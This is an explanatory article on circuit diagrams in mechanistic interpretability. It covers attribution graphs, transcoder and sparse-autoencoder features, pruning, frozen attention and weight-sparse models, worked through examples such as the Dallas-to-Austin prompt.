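# Granularity and legibility in circuit diagrams of neural networks

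## What does a circuit diagram show, and why is the full one hard to read?

A circuit diagram shows which internal parts of a neural network produced a particular output and how those parts influenced one another. Boxes stand for the parts and arrows for the influences. Researchers draw these diagrams mostly for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to describe the inner workings of trained networks in terms a person can follow. Training, not engineers, produces the mechanisms inside language models, so researchers use circuit diagrams to try to find out what those mechanisms are.

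A circuit diagram in a published paper often has fewer than ten boxes, but the graph behind it can have thousands of parts and millions of connections. Researchers make the small diagram by deleting most of the parts and merging many of the rest. To judge whether it still describes the network accurately, readers need some idea of what the full graph contains.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and outputs one new token at a time. At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each takes the residual stream as input and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

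A typical layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the word "is" can copy information from the earlier word "Dallas". The attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each position receives from each earlier one. The MLP works within a single position and consists of a large bank of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

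Neurons make poor boxes for a circuit diagram. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated kinds of text, so no short label fits them. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for drawing circuits, adds that neurons' activations are often slightly above or below zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron counts as active.

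To get better units, researchers train an auxiliary network on the activity of the model. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that stands in for an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output, using a very large set of units of which only a few may be active at once. These units are the features, and there are often 32 times as many of them as there are numbers in the input, or more. With x for the residual stream at one position and ŷ for the predicted MLP output, and leaving out constant terms, a transcoder computes

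a = f(W_enc x)  and  ŷ = W_dec a.

Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, which determines the inputs on which the feature is active. The product of that vector with x is the feature's pre-activation. The function f sets low values to zero, giving the activation a. Each feature also has a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, which the feature adds to the output when it is active. Training penalizes both prediction error and activity, which leads many features to match a concept that people can describe. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. For example, they label a feature "say Austin" if it mainly raises the score of the token "Austin".

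### From the model to a graph

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method behind most of the diagrams discussed here. The method replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model is, on its own, a rough copy of the original. The largest version for an 18-layer research model produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of a set of test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

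Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections so that, for any single prompt, the replacement model's output exactly matches the original model's. They add an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the features failed to reconstruct there. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. The result is called the local replacement model. The corrections guarantee that its output matches, so the match is not evidence that the features compute the output in the same way as the original model. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

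An attribution graph shows the local replacement model's computation on a single prompt. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features (each at a particular token position), the error terms, and the likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they bring activity into the graph from a source that nobody can interpret.

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t and gives the direct influence of one on the other. For a source that is a feature, its size is

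A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

the activation of s times the linear weight from s to t. To get the weight, one takes the decoder vector of s, carries it forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and measures how far it lines up with the encoder vector of t. Since freezing has removed every nonlinearity between the two features, this is an exact calculation for the local replacement model. The incoming edges of a feature then add up to its pre-activation:

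h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s.

In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so the edge between them is 2. A "state" feature contributes another 1.5, and an error node contributes −0.5. These add up to the "Texas" feature's pre-activation of 3, so the edges show how much came from each source. To trace influence over several steps, such as from "Dallas" through "Texas" to the output, a reader follows paths through the graph.

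An attribution graph describes a single prompt, because its activations and frozen attention patterns come from that prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by several laboratories, compares attribution graphs to execution traces in programming. Such a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show the model's general method for addition.

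### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorized a direct link between the two cities. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, put the question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The simplest version of what they found is a chain:

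Dallas → Texas → Austin

The paper's own diagram has a second path, in which features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, and these join with the "Texas" features to promote "say Austin". The researchers then tested the diagram on the original model. When they pushed the "Dallas" features below zero, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model has an intermediate step roughly like the one in the chain.

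The graph also contains direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The review by several laboratories reports both routes in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a reworded version of the prompt. A reader who sees only the three-word chain would think the model answers by reasoning alone, when both models also rely on memory.

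The raw graph is much larger than the chain and harder to read. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) computed one for the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B, and it contained 1,182 features even after they had dropped the least influential nodes. Feature 74108 of layer 20, for example, has an activation of 3.6 at the token "is", and on this prompt it looks like a detector for that word. Birardi and Paulo then ran it on five other sentences and found that it was active on various small words that come just before "capital", which makes it a "say capital" feature. A reader of the raw graph has to investigate node after node in this way. Many of the nodes also do not fit neatly into the chain. Lindsey and colleagues found a "Texas" feature in Haiku that is active on text about law and government in Texas, and another feature, late in the model,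 that lowers the score of "Austin" in places where "Austin" is the likely next word.

The Dallas prompt is also a favorable example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

### How large the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token. They measured averages of 88 for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 235 for Haiku's. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so at Haiku's rate it would have about 2,350 feature nodes. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one, but by a rough count more than a million pairs of nodes meet both conditions. This is consistent with the paper's statement that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

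The usual remedy is pruning, which deletes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, but this often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A stricter threshold gives a smaller graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) cut the Dallas graph of Gemma-2-2B to 42 features. They used different transcoders from Birardi and Paulo, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

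Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting experiments to check it. Patel and colleagues repeat their figure of one to two hours, and Birardi and Paulo also cite earlier work for their two hours per prompt. The estimate therefore seems to rest on one team's experience with software it had built for the purpose, not on a timed study. A newcomer would presumably need longer. Even at an hour each, a thousand graphs would take one person about half a working year.

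Merging nodes into groups (supernodes) leaves less to read, but the result can still be complicated. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, 2026) includes a grouped graph for the Dallas question in the larger open model Llama 3.1 8B. Many of its groups have labels about other states and their capitals and hardly affect the answer. The probability of "Austin" was 96.5 percent when the researchers altered the group "western state capitals" and 52.7 percent when they altered "Dallas Texas".

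### Where a diagram can lose touch with the model

Granularity is how fine the parts of a diagram are. A diagram for the Dallas prompt can show 1,182 separate features or just three words in a row. Legibility is how easily a reader can draw correct conclusions from the diagram, so a diagram that quickly leads everyone to the same mistake is not legible. Faithfulness is the degree to which the diagram's claims are true of the model itself. People measure faithfulness with quite different tests, so a claim of faithfulness means little until the reader knows which test was used.

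A circuit diagram can lose faithfulness to the model when researchers build the attribution graph, when they prune it, and when they group the remaining nodes. An experiment on the original model, such as the swap of Texas for California, tests all three steps together, but only coarsely. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show which details of the diagram are right.

A graph can misrepresent the model because a transcoder can match the model's activity through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With ordinary single-layer transcoders, the graph has chains in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other from layer to layer. With cross-layer transcoders, these chains collapse into a few early features. The second graph is much easier to read, but if the model really does reinforce these features across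 layers, that graph is wrong about how the model gets to Denmark.

Pruning also introduces error. In the full graph, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, but every deleted edge had some value, so the remaining edges no longer do. *DifFRACT* (2026), a paper on circuits in image-generating diffusion models, measures this error. Pruning there left about 2.4 times fewer nodes and ten times fewer edges, and raised the average relative error of the sums by about 4 percentage points. That increase is modest, but the pruning was also much milder than the default for language models.

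Fewer measurements exist for the last step, from pruned graph to grouped diagram. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior their hand-drawn diagrams account for, because these diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts, like the features that indicate a prompt is about math. Birardi and Paulo report scores for a public hand-made diagram of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, which has 21 features in five named groups. The diagram's features carry 30 percent of the influence that flows from the input tokens to the output. A more lenient score, the share of input to the diagram's nodes that comes from grouped features, is 70 percent. The chain from Dallas to Austin may therefore be real and still carry a minority of the influence. Both scores measure only what the diagram leaves out, so they would be the same if someone had sorted the 21 features into the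 wrong five groups.

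## What can the parts of a circuit diagram be?

Researchers must decide what counts as a node before they can prune or group a circuit graph. The attribution graphs described so far use transcoder features as nodes, but a node can also be a whole layer, an attention head, an MLP or a neuron. Each choice supports a different kind of statement about how the model processes the Dallas prompt.

| Node | What it means if the node matters | What stays unclear |
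|---|---|---|
| Layer at one position | Something in this layer at "Dallas" affects the answer. | Whether attention or the MLP is responsible |
| Attention head | The head moves something from "Dallas" to "is" that affects the answer. | What it moves: the city's name, its state, or only the fact that it is a place |
| MLP | Processing at this position affects the answer. | Whether the MLP supplies the state, marks the question as one about capitals, or both |
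| Neuron | This unit's activity affects the answer. | Which of the neuron's several meanings matters here |
| Feature | A pattern with a describable meaning, such as "Texas", affects the answer. | Whether the model itself uses that pattern as a unit |

The coarse units, heads and MLPs, are few enough in a small model for a person to list them all. They are parts of the model itself, so nobody has to train an auxiliary network that might misrepresent them. Much of the early research on circuits in language models used these units. Researchers would replace a head's activity with its activity on a different prompt and check whether the answer changed. The drawback, according to Ameisen and colleagues, is that these components play many unrelated roles across the text a model handles. A head that carries place names on the Dallas prompt may do something different on another.

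The size of a node also depends on whether it covers one token position or all of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keep or delete a node at all positions together. Node counts from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

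Much of the research on features uses sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, while a sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and reconstructs that same list:

a = f(W_enc x)  and  x̂ = W_dec a.

The symbols have the same meaning as for transcoders. In both cases, training rewards accurate predictions and limits activity, so both can have problems caused by that limit.

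### Features that are too narrow

The features that such a network learns make up its dictionary. A larger dictionary covers more concepts, but it also tends to break up the concepts that a smaller one had, which is called feature splitting. Where a small dictionary has one feature for punctuation marks, a larger one may have separate features for commas, periods and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represent new concepts.

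Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognize, and whether one feature or two would be better depends on the research question. Splitting becomes a problem when a researcher wants to make a claim broader than any one of the features.

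Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew. Each feature may still have a sensible meaning, such as one type of sentence in which "during" fits. But to show that the model is about to write "during", a researcher has to group several features under that label instead of using a single node, and the group may need different features on another prompt. A smaller transcoder would have broader features, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

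The check doesn't show that Haiku lacks a general mechanism for "during", because the transcoder may have done the splitting. Lindsey and colleagues, in their review for several laboratories, raise the same doubt about rhymes. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for "-ent" itself. The model may really combine these rough cues, or the transcoder may have split a single rhyme feature. The review also gives a case in which features hide a larger structure. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show many "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. Transcoder training preserves information but not its geometry, so a diagram made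 of these features can be accurate for each sum and still miss the general method.

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the affected feature looks general. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A second feature, for variants of "short", is active there instead. Its decoder vector aligns only about a fifth as well with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's does, but the feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder vector, ablating it had no significant effect.

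The limit on activity causes this. Let s and h be perpendicular unit vectors, with s the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short". On the token "short", the model's activity includes s + h. If the two features have decoder vectors s and h, both must be active, and their activations add up to 2. If the "short" feature instead has the decoder vector (s + h)/√2, it can reproduce the sum alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favors a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on "short".

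Chanin and colleagues got the same result with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. But when one feature occurred only alongside a broader one, the autoencoder's version of the broader feature was inactive wherever the narrower one was present. They also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, and their results suggest that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity is not enough to fix it. A node's absence from a circuit diagram is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the corresponding feature. On a prompt about the word "short", a graph made of these features would have no "starts with S" node, and a reader might conclude that the model had ignored the first letter.

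### One node for a step that repeats

A graph can also have several nodes for one concept because the model repeats a step in layer after layer. A feature of a single-layer transcoder can contribute only to the MLP output of its own layer. If the MLPs of seven layers all strengthen the representation of "Copenhagen", single-layer transcoders need a "Copenhagen" feature in each of the seven. A cross-layer transcoder can manage with one. It predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ as

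ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

Here a(k) stands for the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W_dec(k→ℓ) holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. A "Copenhagen" feature in layer 1 has a separate decoder vector for every layer from 1 onward, so it can supply what all seven MLPs add.

In the Zagreb–Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph has a path of length seven made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features. In the cross-layer graph, only the layer 1 features of that path remain. Ameisen and colleagues also report that the average length of paths from the input tokens to the output, weighted by path strength, is 3.7 with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

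The shorter graph has fewer links to interpret, and readers don't have to work out that seven nodes belong together. It is also less likely to be missing a step. If a single-layer transcoder has no feature for one of the seven steps, a reader following the path backward can't trace it past that point.

However, the merged graph may misstate how the model gets to "Denmark", which would affect predictions. If the model works like the single-layer graph, suppressing "Denmark" halfway through should weaken "Copenhagen" in the layers after it. The merged graph has no later "Copenhagen" features, so it gives no reason to expect this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk but leave open to what extent the model itself has this loop. The drop from 3.7 to 2.3 therefore shows that the graph is simpler but doesn't establish that it describes the model better.

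Cross-layer transcoders also take more compute to train. Lindsey and colleagues compared cross-layer and single-layer transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They measured how much of the influence on the output came through features rather than error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, but the single-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". The single-layer version may be the safer choice for questions about the order of steps across layers.

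### Dictionaries with several levels

Ordinary dictionaries are flat lists, and researchers have to choose their size in advance. Bussmann and colleagues train one dictionary that works at several sizes. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, which they named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order. It has to reconstruct the input from a small set at the start of the list, then from a larger set that includes the small one, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from an auxiliary term, training minimizes

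L = Σ ‖x − x̂(m)‖², summed over the chosen sizes m,

where x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features. The early features have to give a reasonable reconstruction without help from the later ones, which pushes them toward broad concepts. Later features can specialize. This also removes much of the incentive for absorption. If an early "starts with S" feature were inactive on "short", the smallest reconstruction would lose that information, because it has no "short" feature to make up for it.

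Bussmann and colleagues began by showing absorption in ordinary autoencoders, using a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words was inactive on it. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka version kept the broad feature active together with the narrow ones, while an ordinary autoencoder did not. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka version had clearly less absorption. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, and it took somewhat longer to train.

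With such a dictionary, a diagram could in principle let a reader expand a broad node into narrower ones. Bussmann and colleagues tested the features on tasks such as detecting or erasing a concept, but they didn't test them in circuits and so give no circuit sizes. In an attribution graph, worse reconstruction would presumably mean larger error nodes. The choice of nodes would also still depend partly on chance. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

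A meta-autoencoder takes the decoder vectors of an existing dictionary as data and breaks each one down into a few more basic vectors. For example, it might split a feature for "red triangle" into "red" and "triangle". Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues for the finding that features are often composites of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues mention meta-autoencoders as a possible way to group related features, since two narrow features may share a component. But a meta-autoencoder approximates the dictionary, which itself approximates the model, and neither Bussmann's team nor Ameisen's uses one to build a circuit.

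### Circuits made of neurons

Some researchers have gone back to neurons, because these need no auxiliary network and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output as the baseline. That output is the list of numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream, and each number mixes the activations of all the MLP's neurons. Arora and colleagues use the activations before they are mixed. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect a single activation to have a meaning of its own, and much less reason to expect it of a single number in the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching from outputs to activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

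The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fixed every node outside it at its average activation. With m for the difference between the logits of the two verbs, they define

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)],

where m(nothing) is the difference when all nodes are at their averages. If the full model prefers "are" by 4, the circuit by 3.8 and the fully ablated model by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. With an improved way to estimate each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for a score close to 1, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. This is about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. The connections were much more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to get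 above 80 percent.

For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups that match the ones in Haiku, from "Dallas" and "Texas" to "say Austin". When they changed the activity of one group at a time, the model's top answer changed for every group except "state". Changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. These results are good evidence that some neurons have roles a person can understand. They are weaker evidence about the other 234, since the researchers chose the 23 for their clear descriptions.

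Arora and colleagues write that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Several of them later built *ADAG*, which groups the neurons and describes each group. Using neurons therefore avoids the errors a transcoder introduces, but the neurons still need to be grouped.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on measures of interpretability and completeness. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest activations, when they should have kept those with the most influence on the output. Arora and colleagues' own experiments compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, so their work doesn't show how neurons would do against cross-layer transcoders.

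### Models with few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, change the model itself by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. In their diagrams, a node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. Since attention channels can be nodes, the diagrams can also show why the model attends where it does, which attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns cannot.

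For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted text equally well.

The clearest example in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) is a circuit for closing strings in Python, where the closing quotation mark has to match the opening one. The diagram shows all 12 nodes and 9 edges of the circuit, with no grouping. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type forward. The paper reports that the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model and that removing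 it makes the model fail.

A less tidy circuit, for nested lists, has an attention head that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and both the full model and dense models of similar ability did fail on long nested lists. To get this diagram, the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They note that this amounts to merging nodes, which can hide superposition. The six channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

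Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As a way around this, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quote type and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes single weights as the units and finds that many of the nonzero ones can be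 explained individually, far more than in dense models.

A small circuit can still misrepresent a sparse model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the experiment with simple English stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It also tested a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, although the model is very unlikely to have learned such a rule. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. In another circuit, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. On a harder pronoun task, the full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people in the sentence had the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits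 were almost always wrong.

The fellow blames the search for the smallest circuit rather than the sparse training. Deleting many nodes at once can make their effects cancel out, so that a few remaining nodes happen to give the right answer. A commenter on the post suspected the same problem in recent work on neurons but had not checked. The fellow also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, the fellow writes, but with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

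## What is left out before anything is grouped?

An attribution graph is an incomplete account of the model even before anyone groups its nodes. Some parts of the computation never enter the graph because of how researchers build it, and drawing the same graph in more detail doesn't bring them back. Researchers remove other parts when they prune the full graph. A looser pruning threshold restores those parts but makes the graph bigger.

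### Frozen attention

The largest omission comes from freezing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output. These edges show that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it copied from that position. It probably did so because the earlier "Sally" also came right after "Aunt". Attention heads that continue repeated patterns like this are called induction heads, and older methods could already explain them in small models. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step back here.

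The researchers give a multiple-choice question as a more serious case. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the letter in front of 1945. It doesn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other years, which is the only interesting part of the task. The researchers found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter, but the researchers had to find them by hand.

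Leaving out how the model decides where to attend can also make an important token look irrelevant. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Their perturbation experiments wouldn't reveal this because they also hold attention patterns fixed. More recent work, such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still freezes attention this way.

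### Attention as pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of what is missing. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions. The query position is the one that receives information, and the key position is the one it may come from. The head then converts the scores into the attention pattern, whose weights add up to 1. In a standard attention layer the score is

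score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If each residual stream is written as a sum of feature vectors v multiplied by their activations a, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

score(q, k) = Σ a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j), summed over features i at q and j at k,

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term gives the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

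On the Aunt Sally prompt, this showed that the relevant heads respond to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the score calculation of about 3 to 10 percent of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names instead. On the World War II question, "correct answer" features raised the scores of the heads that carry the answer, and raised them more where the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

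Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to each edge. An ordinary attribution graph sums the influence across all heads, which can hide the step that matters. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question has "red" instead. Features at the word "banana" feed into the judgment in both cases, but one set of heads carries their influence when the color fits and another set carries it when the color doesn't. The differences between the features themselves don't explain the different answers.

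These additions make the graph larger and its edges less exact. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They lose the linear attributions through MLPs that transcoders provide, and they warn that the attributions they use instead may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt at hand. There are also many feature pairs to consider. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 terms. Most will be small, but the researchers call even their picture of several independent pairs a dramatic oversimplification. The method also explains scores one position at a time, although positions compete for attention. To learn why a head did not attend somewhere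 else, a researcher still has to look through the other scores by hand.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to train a model further so that it uses few attention connections. For the sentence "The opposite of 'large' is", explaining 80 percent of the attribution took more than forty heads in the dense model and five in the sparse one. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to explain 90 percent of the attribution. However, these smaller graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

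Another approach is to give attention its own nodes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents work by OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, which adds units called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention) to the usual transcoder features. The team calls the result a complete replacement model, meaning that attention and MLP layers both have a substitute, though not necessarily an exact one. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, can draw such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, with triangles for attention units and circles for transcoder features. Each active attention unit adds a node that somebody has to label. Anthropic has also tried replacement layers for attention. In a note in its Transformer Circuits Thread, it described the results as "always somewhat messy" and named poorly optimized training as the most likely cause.

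### Inactive features and error nodes

An attribution graph normally contains only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, this suppression reduces the "can't answer" features' activation to zero, and the model answers. Since an edge is the source's activation times a weight, all their outgoing edges would be zero too. The graph therefore omits the step that kept the model from declining.

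Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and collecting the features that were active on at least one of them. This method works well when a researcher already has a contrast in mind, but it helps less with an unfamiliar behavior, where a graph that needs no hypothesis would be most useful.

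Error nodes are in the graph, but nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal features back any further. The researchers don't find this surprising, since the text was unlike most of what the transcoder had seen in training. Even on ordinary text, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku's. On the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues could show that the model uses "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how those features arise.

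### Pruning by influence

The full graph already lacks everything described so far, and pruning then removes most of what it does contain. The method of Ameisen and colleagues ranks each node by its influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. An invented graph with four nodes illustrates this: the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature, a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" (the "suppressor"), and the output "Austin". The table lists the edges, with the target of each edge on the left.

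| Target | From "Dallas" | From "Texas" | From the suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | none | none |
| Suppressor | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |
| "Austin" | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The first step takes absolute values, so −2 becomes 2. The second divides each row by its sum, so every node's inputs add up to 1. The row for "Austin" becomes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the row for the suppressor becomes 0.5 and 0.5, and "Texas" gets all of its input from "Dallas". The resulting matrix is A, with targets as rows and sources as columns.

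A contains only direct influence. The strength of a longer path is the product of the values along it. A² holds the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The row of B for "Austin" gives each node's influence on the answer:

- suppressor: 0.4
- "Texas": 0.4 directly, plus 0.5 × 0.4 through the suppressor, which makes 0.6
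- "Dallas": 0.2 directly, 0.4 through "Texas", 0.2 through the suppressor, and 0.2 through both, which makes 1.0

"Texas" and the suppressor have equally large direct edges to the output, but "Texas" ranks higher because it also acts through the suppressor. If several output tokens are likely, the method averages their rows, weighted by probability. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library starts from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if fewer already cover 95 percent of the probability.

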